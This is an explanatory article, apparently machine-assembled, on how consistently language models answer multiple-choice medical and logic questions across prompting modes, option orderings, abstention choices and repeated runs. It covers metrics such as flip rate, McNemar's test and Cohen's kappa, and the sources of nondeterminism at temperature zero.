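# Consistency of language model answers across prompting modes, datasets and abstention options

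## What answer consistency means and how it is tested

Answer consistency is the degree to which a language model (a program that has learned to continue text) gives the same answer to a question when only the way it is asked changes. Researchers often study it with multiple-choice questions, because two answers either match or do not. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where large collections of exam questions exist and an answer that changes with the wording could do harm. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) defines consistency more loosely, as using language similarly in similar settings or avoiding contradictions, and adds that the field has no standard way of assessing it. Studies therefore differ in what they change and what they hold fixed.

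### One question asked in four ways

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) includes a question from the US medical licensing exam, paraphrased here. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days, some time after unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture is negative. Which is the most likely cause: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* or *Treponema pallidum* (the bacterium that causes syphilis)? The right answer is chlamydia. An experimenter can give a model four versions of this question.

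| Version | What changes | What a consistent model that favours chlamydia does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The model must give its choice at once | Picks chlamydia |
| Chain-of-thought (CoT) answering | The model writes out reasoning before it chooses | Picks chlamydia |
| Abstention option added | "I don't know" joins the four options | Picks chlamydia, unless its first choice was a guess |
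| Correct option removed | "None of the above" takes the place of chlamydia | Picks "None of the above" |

The two prompting modes are direct answering and chain-of-thought (CoT) answering. The patient is the same in both, so if the model flips (chooses a different option in the second mode), at least one of its answers is wrong. The flip alone does not show which mode produced the error.

"I don't know" is an abstention option, a listed choice that lets the model decline the others. Adding it supplies no medical information, but a model with no good grounds for any answer no longer has to guess, as it did under direct answering. Changing from a guess to "I don't know" is an improvement. The change is worrying when the model can answer the question correctly without the abstention option.

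Without chlamydia, the only diagnoses left are distractors, meaning plausible but wrong options. The model's choice should therefore change, but its assessment of each diagnosis should stay the same. A model that now picks syphilis has endorsed a diagnosis that it passed over when chlamydia was available. If "None of the above" replaces chlamydia as option A, a consistent model picks the letter A both times, even though its choice has changed.

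One objection is that the question asks for the *most likely* cause, which is a ranking, so one of the three remaining diagnoses must still rank first. In *To Err is Human, How About Medical Large Language Models?*, Yim, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two doctors and four medical students to name the next-best answer to 25 such questions if the correct one were unavailable. The two doctors agreed on only 40 percent of the questions, but on 21 of the 25, at least three of the six people chose the same answer. So a respondent who reads the question as a ranking often does have a plausible second choice. A fair test has to tell the model to choose "None of the above" once it has ruled out the other options.

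### Consistency is separate from correctness

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small models on 200 licensing-exam questions, each worded five ways: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, one that told the model to act as a physician, and one with minimal framing. The most consistent model was Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It gave the same answer under all five wordings on 127 questions, and 50 of those answers were right (39 percent). On the other 73 questions, its most frequent answer was right 30 times (41 percent), so consistency was not a sign of correctness for this model.

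That is an extreme case from a very small model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in a series of steps, and found that consistent behaviour went with correct results overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most consistent and the most accurate. On the hardest tasks the relation reversed, and 52 of 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong. Some of this reversal follows from the paper's definition of a hard task as one on which the models average below 40 percent. The paper also attributes about 30 percent of the 52 cases to a scorer that rejected right answers in unexpected wording. The rest are real errors that the agents repeated with apparent confidence.

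*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in every one of a set of repeated samples. The paper's tests used 15 samples. Checking a model by asking it the same question again will miss these errors.

A score can also stay nearly level while many of the answers behind it change. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared direct and CoT answering on 4,183 questions, using the smaller version of Google's medical model MedGemma. Accuracy fell from 47.6 percent with direct answering to 41.9 percent with CoT, a net loss of 238 correct answers, as 750 answers went from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right. If the two groups had been equal in size, accuracy would have stayed the same despite more than a thousand changed answers. The 1,262 changes that the paper reports are the sum of these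 two groups, so the count seems to omit moves from one wrong option to another, and the true number of flips was probably higher. Researchers therefore report a flip rate, the share of questions whose answers change between two conditions, as well as the difference in accuracy.

Flips can also show that a wrong choice isn't due to a simple gap in knowledge. Yim and colleagues give the example of a question about which artery or vein stops a fused "horseshoe" kidney from rising during development. When GPT-4 reasoned first and then chose from a list of five options, it wrongly picked the superior mesenteric artery. When asked the same question without the list, it named the correct option, the inferior mesenteric artery, along with the gonadal vessels.

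### From probabilities to a choice

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the probabilities of the option letters for the man with painful urination are 60 percent for A (chlamydia), 30 for D (syphilis) and 5 each for B and C. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 sharpens this distribution to about 70, 26, 2 and 2. Raising it to 2 flattens the distribution to about 44, 31, 13 and 13. At temperature 0 the formula is undefined, so the software always takes the most probable token.

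At a temperature of 0.7, the model in this example would answer "syphilis" about one time in four, even with the same prompt. Two identical runs would agree about 56 percent of the time, a rate called self-agreement. Any study that samples at such a temperature has to separate answer changes caused by its change of prompt from those that would have happened anyway.

Log-probability scoring is one way to avoid the draw. It takes the option letter with the highest probability as the answer and generates no text. Sadanandan and Behzadan use this method and call it cloze scoring. In the example, it returns A every time, and it would do the same if A were only slightly more probable than the next option. The answer therefore looks equally firm in both cases unless the experimenter also reports the probabilities.

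In CoT answering, the model samples each token of its reasoning, and the probabilities of the final letter depend on everything written before it, so an early word can send the reasoning toward another diagnosis. Temperature 0 removes the random draws, but the written reasoning still changes the context in which the model computes its final letter. Hariprasad ran every test at temperature 0 to rule out sampling as a cause of the changes, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did when they compared prompting modes. This is a good precaution, but Yim and colleagues still saw GPT-4's accuracy vary slightly when they repeated identical prompts at temperature 0.

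All of this assumes that the model replies with one of the options. A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, may instead continue an exam question with another exam question. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and developers often follow this with training on human preferences. Hariprasad included one model without instruction tuning, Meditron-7B, which had been trained on a large body of medical literature. On a set of yes/no/maybe questions, 99 percent of its responses contained no valid answer, compared with zero to about 7 percent for the four instruction-tuned models.

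### The datasets

Three medical question sets recur in this research. The chlamydia question comes from MedQA, whose English part holds 12,723 questions from US licensing exams and practice tests. Many of them are built around a description of a patient. The benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026) still uses MedQA. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) introduced a larger set of the same name, with 193,155 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests. These questions cover 21 subjects and are shorter, averaging about 13 tokens.

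JAMA Clinical Challenges consists of real cases that the American Medical Association's journals select for their difficulty and unusual presentation. Chen, Fang and colleagues collected 1,524 of these cases, each with four options, for *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024). The average case is nearly three times as long as a MedQA question. They kept the text but dropped the images, which may make some cases harder than the journals intended, since many are from ophthalmology and dermatology. The same paper explains that MedQA has five options in some studies and four in others because one version drops a wrong option at random.

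*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 of these questions. "Maybe" is the correct answer to 11 percent of them, so choosing it does not count as abstaining.

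FLD and FOLIO are logic datasets. Each problem gives some premises and a conclusion, and the model must judge the conclusion from the premises alone. People wrote the 1,430 conclusions in *FOLIO* (Han and colleagues, 2022). In one example, the premises list six kinds of wild turkey and state that Tom is a wild turkey but none of the first five kinds. The conclusion that Tom belongs to the sixth kind is therefore true. It is unknown whether Joey is a wild turkey, because no premise mentions Joey. FLD contains chains of formal deduction. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled it evenly across proofs of one to 20 steps in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*.

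For their main test, Ling and colleagues kept only problems with a definite answer, 250 true and 250 false from each logic set, and added "Unknown" as a third choice. "Unknown" is therefore never right, and a model that picks it has abstained on a question with a provable answer. The researchers did the same with 500 MedQA questions, as in the third version of the chlamydia question.

### The design of CLEAR

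The widest test of the other three versions is *CLEAR* (CLinical Evaluation of Ambiguity and Reliability; Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA and JAMA Clinical Challenges. It rebuilds each question several times, pairing the correct answer with one distractor and then with more, up to three, or four for MedQA. The added distractors are picked at random from the question's own list. Guessing succeeds half the time with one distractor and a fifth of the time with four, so some drop in accuracy is expected from the lower odds alone.

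Each question has four forms at each size. One form includes the correct answer, and the other three each replace it with a different abstention option ("None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance"). For example, the chlamydia question with two distractors might offer chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis in one form, and "I don't know", tuberculosis and syphilis in another. Every form runs in both prompting modes, which gives 32 versions of each MedQA question and 24 of each question from the other two sets. Direct answers are limited to a single token.

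The test measures how often the model picks the correct answer when it is listed (accuracy) and how often it picks the abstention option when the correct answer is missing (the abstention rate). Guo and colleagues call accuracy minus the abstention rate the humility deficit. They treat the three abstention wordings as equivalent ways to avoid committing to a wrong answer, which is debatable. A model that identifies chlamydia from the description but finds it missing from the list can accurately choose "None of the above", whereas "I don't know" would be false. A lower abstention rate with "I don't know" could therefore reflect the literal meaning of the words as well as a lack of caution.

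A separate condition offers both "None of the above" and "I don't know" alongside the distractors. Under the instructions, the model should choose the first only if it can rule out every listed answer, and the second only if it is not certain enough to decide. None of these conditions offers an abstention option alongside the correct answer, so CLEAR cannot test whether offering "I don't know" makes a model less likely to choose correctly.

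Guo and colleagues tested 17 instruction-tuned models. Fifteen are open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between one and 72 billion parameters. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Chat, answered 400 questions per dataset instead of 1,200. For a rate near 50 percent, their margin of error is therefore about plus or minus five percentage points, compared with about three for the open models, so small differences on the OpenAI models deserve little weight.

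Guo and colleagues ran all tests at a temperature of 0.7 to match the models' default setting in deployment. They describe no repeat runs of an unchanged question in their methods. A single flip between direct and chain-of-thought answers may therefore be due to random sampling, though averaging over 400 or 1,200 questions removes much of this noise from the rates.

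## How agreement between answers is measured

The flip rate counts changes in the content of an answer, regardless of its letter. Suppose a model chooses chlamydia when it is option A, and an experimenter then moves chlamydia to C. The model has flipped if it answers A again, because A now stands for a different diagnosis, but not if it answers C.

Papers differ in which answer changes they count as flips. *Are You Sure?* (2023), which studies what models do when a user challenges their answers, counts every change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compares models with their compressed versions, counts only changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. Of the two, only *Are You Sure?* would count a change from one wrong answer to another, such as from syphilis to tuberculosis.

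### What a difference in accuracy leaves out

A table of right and wrong answers under two conditions holds more information than the two accuracies. These are the counts that Sadanandan and Behzadan give for direct and CoT answering on the smaller MedGemma model:

| | CoT right | CoT wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 1,511 | 750 | 2,261 |
| Direct wrong | 512 | 1,410 | 1,922 |
| Total | 2,023 | 2,160 | 4,183 |

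The 5.7-point drop in accuracy is calculated only from the total numbers of correct answers. The 1,262 answers that changed between right and wrong make up 30 percent of the set, more than five times the net loss.

The same relation holds for any two conditions. Let *b* be the number of questions that go from right to wrong, *c* the number that go from wrong to right, *w* the number that go from one wrong option to another, and *N* the number of questions. Then

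|*b* − *c*| / *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*) / *N* ≤ (*b* + *c* + *w*) / *N*

The difference in accuracy is a lower bound on the flip rate. The two are equal only if all flips are losses or all are gains.

For MedGemma, *w* is unknown. The model could have switched to a different wrong option on any number of the 1,410 questions that it got wrong in both modes, so its flip rate is between 30 and 64 percent. Finding the exact rate would require the individual answers. Some distractors are much more attractive than others, so the range can't be narrowed by assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the three distractors, in which case two unrelated wrong answers would differ two times in three. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that the wrong answers of two different models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread predicts.

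The totals in the table also conflict with the paper's headline accuracies. The totals imply accuracies of 54.1 percent for direct answering and 48.4 percent for CoT, while the headline figures are 47.6 and 41.9 percent. The gap between direct answering and CoT is 5.7 points in both cases, so the counts of 750 and 512 may well be right. The counts of 1,511 and 1,410 are less certain. If the headline accuracies are correct, the upper limit on the flip rate rises to 70 percent.

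A model can keep the same accuracy even when many of its answers change. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate how many can change under quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. If the original and the quantized model both score 60 percent, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 20 to 60 percent. If it is 20 percent, the answers to 80 percent of the questions have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Fewer answers can change when accuracy is higher. If a model scores 95 percent under both conditions, at most 10 percent of its answers can have changed, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

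### McNemar's test

With 1,262 changed results, some imbalance between gains and losses would arise by luck. If CoT made no difference to MedGemma's accuracy overall, each of these questions would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, and the two counts would both be near 631. McNemar's test asks whether 750 and 512 are too far apart for that. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the basic form of the statistic:

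χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 238² / 1,262 ≈ 44.9

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in only one comparison out of 20, and 44.9 in fewer than one in a billion. Some papers, such as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. This correction matters for small samples, but here it only lowers the result to 44.5. The calculation leaves out questions that MedGemma got right in both modes or wrong in both, because they don't show which mode is better.

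McNemar's test therefore tests accuracy, not consistency. If the same 1,262 changes had split evenly between the two directions, the statistic would have been zero. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a nearly even split. Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice under the same prompt. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of them, four in one direction and three in the other. The test gave *P* = 1, meaning no evidence of a systematic difference, even though more than a third of the verdicts had changed.

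The statistic also grows with the number of questions. With a tenth as many questions and the same proportions, MedGemma's result would be about 4.5 instead of 44.9. *IRTIQA* (2026) also reports |*b* − *c*| / (*b* + *c*), which does not grow with the number of questions. It runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when all the changes go one way. The evidence that CoT lowered MedGemma's accuracy is very strong, but its value on this second measure is 0.19 because the changes were fairly mixed, with 59 percent losses and 41 percent gains.

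### Cohen's kappa

MedGemma was right under both direct answering and CoT, or wrong under both, on 70 percent of the questions. Much of this agreement would occur by chance. If its successes in one mode were unrelated to its successes in the other, it would still be right in both on about 26 percent of the questions and wrong in both on about 24 percent, because it is right about half the time in each mode.

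Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the standard formula, which *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) also uses, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.698 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499) ≈ 0.40

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value for MedGemma's two modes is about 0.40. Using the headline accuracies gives 0.39, so the discrepancy makes little difference here.

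This value measures agreement on whether answers were right or wrong, and kappa for the chosen options would be different. MedGemma chose the letter A on 45.9 percent of questions under direct answering and 52.3 percent under CoT. Because it chose A so often, two unrelated sets of its answers would match by chance on about 33 percent of questions, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose the four letters equally often. It is unknown how often MedGemma switched from one wrong option to another, so kappa for the chosen options could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.55.

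Kappa becomes hard to interpret when a model is nearly always right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two modes, with 950 right in both, 10 wrong in both, 20 right only in the first, and 20 right only in the second. Its agreement is 96 percent, but chance agreement is already 94.2 percent, so kappa is only 0.31. By this measure the model would be less consistent than MedGemma. *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, therefore also reports Gwet's AC1. This coefficient uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one category comes to dominate, and AC1 would be about 0.96 in this example. For the strongest current models on exam questions, the plain flip rate is easier to interpret than kappa, provided that accuracy is reported with it.

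### More than two versions: reordering the options

When an experimenter asks each question in several versions, the flip rate usually means the share of questions on which at least one answer differs from the rest. It therefore depends on the number of versions, and two flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports that a group of open models had an average flip rate on four-option questions of 37.7 percent over four orderings of the options and 47.2 percent over all 24 possible orderings.

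MedGemma appears to be very sensitive to the order of the answer options. Sadanandan and Behzadan rearranged the options in four ways and compared each result with the original. The flip rate was 36.1 percent when only the wrong options changed places, 57.8 percent after a random shuffle, 72.9 percent after a rotation by one place, and 69.7 percent after a rotation by two, for an average of 59.1 percent.

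This figure may be too high. Accuracy after the rotations was only 20 to 22 percent, which is worse than guessing. But in a separate test on 1,000 of the questions, the same researchers translated each letter back to its original option and found an average accuracy of 45.1 percent over four orderings, with 70 percent agreement between them. One possible explanation for both results is that the 59.1 percent comes from comparing letters instead of the options they stood for. A model that chose the right diagnosis both times would then count as having flipped because its letter had changed.

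In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) compared the options themselves across all rotations, at temperature 0, on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark with 57 subjects. The flip rate was 20.3 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, 22.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31.2 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 54.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A small model can therefore have a flip rate above 50 percent even when flips are counted correctly.

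Their results also show that flips can become rarer without any gain in accuracy. When GPT-4.1 mini answered before seeing the options and then matched its answer to one of them, its flip rate fell by 7.6 points but its accuracy hardly changed. Ok and colleagues found something similar when they combined each ordering with its reverse and took the option with the highest joint probability. The answers to many questions stopped flipping, but about two in five of these answers were wrong.

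Ok and colleagues tested newer models with four orderings, again on MMLU questions, and report flip rates of 3.6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, 11.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.2 percent for GPT-6 Luna. Part of this is random variation between runs, since the models changed 1.7, 6.2 and 16.8 percent of their answers, respectively, when the researchers repeated the original ordering.

### Scores that require agreement on every version

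*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest standard to medical questions. Each question appears in seven versions, and a model gets credit only if all seven answers agree. The benchmark has 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 895 from the medical subjects of MMLU. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the strongest of the 11 models and of the smaller MedGemma on each version.

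| Version | What changes | GPT-5-mini | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 90.6 | 64.6 |
| Fixed position | The correct option always stands at D | 90.1 | 60.1 |
| No labels | The options have no letters, so the model writes out its choice | 89.3 | 60.1 |
| Roman numerals | I to IV replace A to D | 80.8 | 63.5 |
| Select incorrect | The model lists the three wrong options | 90.1 | 40.7 |
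| None provided | "None of the provided options" replaces the correct option | 64.1 | 5.9 |
| Open-ended | The model sees no options and writes its own answer | 85.8 | 69.9 |

Let *a*₁(*x*) to *a*₇(*x*) be the model's answers to the seven versions of question *x*, each translated back to one of the original options. The expression in braces counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

ReCon = (1/*N*) Σₓ 1{*a*₁(*x*) = *a*₂(*x*) = … = *a*₇(*x*)}

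ReAcc = (1/*N*) Σₓ 1{*a*₁(*x*) = *a*₂(*x*) = … = *a*₇(*x*) = the correct option}

ReCon is the share of questions with seven matching answers, right or wrong, and ReAcc is the share with seven correct answers. Translating answers into options is simple except in the open-ended version, where another language model has to match the free text to an option. Its matches agreed with human judgement on 95.5 percent of a sample of 300 answers. Up to 10 percent of the open-ended answers on a dataset did not clearly match any option. The paper excludes these answers from ReCon in one passage but counts them as disagreements in another.

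The main scores, in percent, average the three question sets. The last two columns leave out the "None provided" version.

| Model | Mean accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc, six versions | ReCon, six versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 58.0 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 45.6 | 50.7 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2 | 35.8 | 39.8 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
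| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 26.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 24.9 | 30.8 |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that high accuracy masks low reliability. The gap between 84.4 and 58.0 percent is large, but some of it comes from how the score is calculated. If each of six format changes independently leaves 95 percent of a model's answers unchanged, the share of questions with the same answer throughout is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent. After 25 changes it would be 28 percent. A model can therefore look unreliable across many versions even if each change affects few of its answers. The study also ran each question only once per version, so random variation between runs lowers the scores further.

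The changes tend to affect the same difficult questions, so their effects are not independent. If they were, GPT-5-mini's seven accuracies would imply that it answers all seven versions correctly about 29 percent of the time, half its actual ReAcc. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, found similar clustering with 26 versions of each MedQA question. When they required a correct answer to every version, GPT-4o lost only about 14 percent of its correct answers. Their method also allows a lower threshold, such as 80 or 90 percent of the versions, so that one wrong answer does not count as much as complete inconsistency.

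ReAcc also cannot be higher than the accuracy on the hardest version. GPT-5-mini's hardest version is "None provided", where its accuracy is 64.1 percent, and this version alone accounts for most of the gap between its mean accuracy and its ReAcc. How to interpret that gap depends largely on whether "None provided" is still the same question as the other versions.

Cocchieri and colleagues describe all their changes as preserving the meaning, but this is doubtful for "None provided". Without chlamydia on the list, the model has to rule out every listed diagnosis instead of ranking them, although the prompt does specify when to choose "None of the provided options". The scoring also treats that choice as equivalent to the missing answer, so a model that would have answered with another unlisted disease gets the same credit as one that would have answered chlamydia. Detecting that the right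 answer is missing is useful, but it is a different ability from giving the same answer twice. Cavalin and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing a distractor with "None of the above", so the correct option stays on the list.

The "select incorrect" version comes closer to asking the original question. If exactly one option is right, naming the three wrong ones identifies it, and the medical facts are unchanged. But the instruction is unusual. GPT-5-mini loses half a point on this version, while MedGemma loses 24 points and Llama 3 8B falls from 65.6 to 31.2 percent. A small model that fails here may know the answer but mishandle the instruction, so the drop is weak evidence of unstable medical judgement.

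The choice of versions also affects how models compare. With all seven versions included, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a much lower ReAcc than GPT-OSS-120B, but without "None provided" its ReAcc is slightly higher. Of the study's three small models with extra medical training, only one has a higher ReAcc than its general-purpose counterpart with all seven versions included, but all three do when "None provided" is left out.

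## Variation when the same question is simply repeated

Language models can change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. *Performance of large language models* (Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 five times each over three months on 335 multiple-choice questions from a radiation and cancer biology study guide, with a new chat for every question. GPT-4 scored between 269 and 274 each time, but it gave the same answer all five times on only 265 questions (79 percent). GPT-3.5 scored between 201 and 208 and gave the same answer every time on 203 questions (61 percent).

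Between the third and fourth attempts, GPT-4's score fell from 274 to 269, but 37 of its answers changed. Eighteen went from right to wrong, 13 from wrong to right, and six from one wrong option to another. Even if GPT-4 had a 50% chance of being right on each of the 70 questions where its answer varied, its score would typically move by only about four points (√(70 × ¼) ≈ 4.2).

Some of these changes may not be random, since the researchers used public web interfaces and the companies could have updated the models in the meantime. But the repeat runs by Ok and colleagues showed that newer models vary too. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran an exam five times on several models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and the scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. These scores don't show how many individual answers changed.

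### Why identical prompts give different answers

At temperatures above 0, answers vary between runs because the model samples tokens at random. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that it chooses option *i*, two independent runs both choose that option with probability *p*ᵢ², so self-agreement is Σ*p*ᵢ². This formula gives the 56 percent for the chlamydia question at temperature 0.7. In CoT answering, *p*ᵢ is the total probability of all reasoning paths that end at option *i*, and an experimenter can usually estimate it only by repeating the question.

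*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports running the same task three times to see how much the results varied, because GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but hosted models can still give different answers because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates how the order of a sum can then change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's score, and adding them in a different order can change the score's last digits.

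The order in which numbers are added depends on how much traffic the server has from other users. The server processes many requests together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic, and its software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The same calculation on the same batch gives the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, does not apply to the normal running of a language model.

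Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

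Rounding can change the chosen token only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token predictions by a small Qwen model when each text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times. Every change occurred where the two highest scores differed by less than 0.05, which was true of only 4.3 percent of steps. When each text ran alone twice, nothing changed.

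When a model reasons at length, a single changed token has more chances to affect the answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was under 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers. Using 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format eliminated the variation in accuracy on this test for both models.

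Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, put 3,380 questions to the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B at temperature 0, then restarted the software and asked them again. The text changed on 25 percent of questions, the final answer on 3.0 percent, and the grade (right or wrong) on 1.4 percent. Sending the questions in a different order caused slightly more changes. Reordering changed 0.3 to 0.4 percent of grades on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and about 6 percent on maths problems that need long derivations. Software that adds numbers in a fixed order eliminated all of these changes but ran about 4 percent slower.

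Users of a hosted model usually can't choose that software. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated tasks at temperature 0 on three commercial services, and the result changed on between 0.7 and 2.7 percent of them. Older results varied much more. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o ten times on 100 college maths questions, and it gave the same answer every time on only half of them. So temperature 0 does not guarantee that an answer will repeat, especially one that follows long reasoning.

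### Separating noise from a real shift

Suppose a model chooses option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ under direct answering and *q*ᵢ under CoT. One run in each mode will disagree with probability 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. This is above zero even if the two distributions are the same, unless the model always gives one answer. To find the part that comes from the change of mode, subtract the average disagreement of each mode with itself:

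(1 − Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) − ½[(1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²) + (1 − Σ*q*ᵢ²)] = ½Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

Suppose a question has two options, which the model chooses with probabilities *p* = (0.8, 0.2) when answering directly and *q* = (0.6, 0.4) when using CoT. The two modes disagree 1 − (0.48 + 0.08) = 44 percent of the time. Two direct answers disagree 32 percent of the time and two CoT answers 48 percent, for an average of 40 percent. So 40 of the 44 percentage points are noise, and 4 are a real shift between the modes.

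Those 4 points are easy to misread because squaring the difference makes a large change look small. The probability of the first option fell from 80 to 60 percent, and it is better to report that change as well. The flip rate can also be high when the probabilities have not shifted. For example, a model that splits its answers evenly between two options in both modes will disagree with itself half the time.

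The calculation needs several runs of each question in each mode, and it should compare only different runs, because a run always agrees with itself. If eight of ten runs give A and two give B, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 64 percent. Squaring the observed shares and adding them would give 68 percent, which is too high because it includes each run's match with itself. The shift also has to be calculated for each question before averaging. If the answers to half the questions change from A to B and the answers to the other half change from B to A, the totals for each letter stay the same even though every answer has changed. CLEAR's flips cannot be divided this way without repeat runs.

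*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to GPT-4.1 when it judges which of two responses is better. Adding a set of judging criteria reversed 5.1 percent of its verdicts, 3.3 points more than rerunning the judge with the same instructions. Describing the task as coding assistance reversed 2.9 percent, only 0.9 points more than the reruns, and the margin of error included zero, so this change may have had no effect beyond the variation between runs.

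A shift in answers can also be real when accuracy barely changes. When Rane stored Qwen3 4B's working memory of the text in a compressed 8-bit format, 3.4 percent of grades changed, about twice as many as after reordering the questions. Compared with one of the original runs, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, so McNemar's test found no significant difference in accuracy.

Even when a change exceeds the noise, the feature that the experimenter meant to test may not have caused it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 100 patient messages in four ways, such as swapping the patient's gender or making the language more colourful. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no triage questions about each version ten times at temperature 0.7. The researchers then pooled the 20 answers to each original and its edited version, shuffled them between the two 10,000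 times, and checked how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one.

Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling would produce. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was no clearer than that of a harmless paraphrase. Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may have occurred because the paraphrase test used different statistics and was more demanding. Still, the result is a good reason to try several wordings of the direct and CoT instructions before attributing a shift to the reasoning.

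### Ten repetitions of each question

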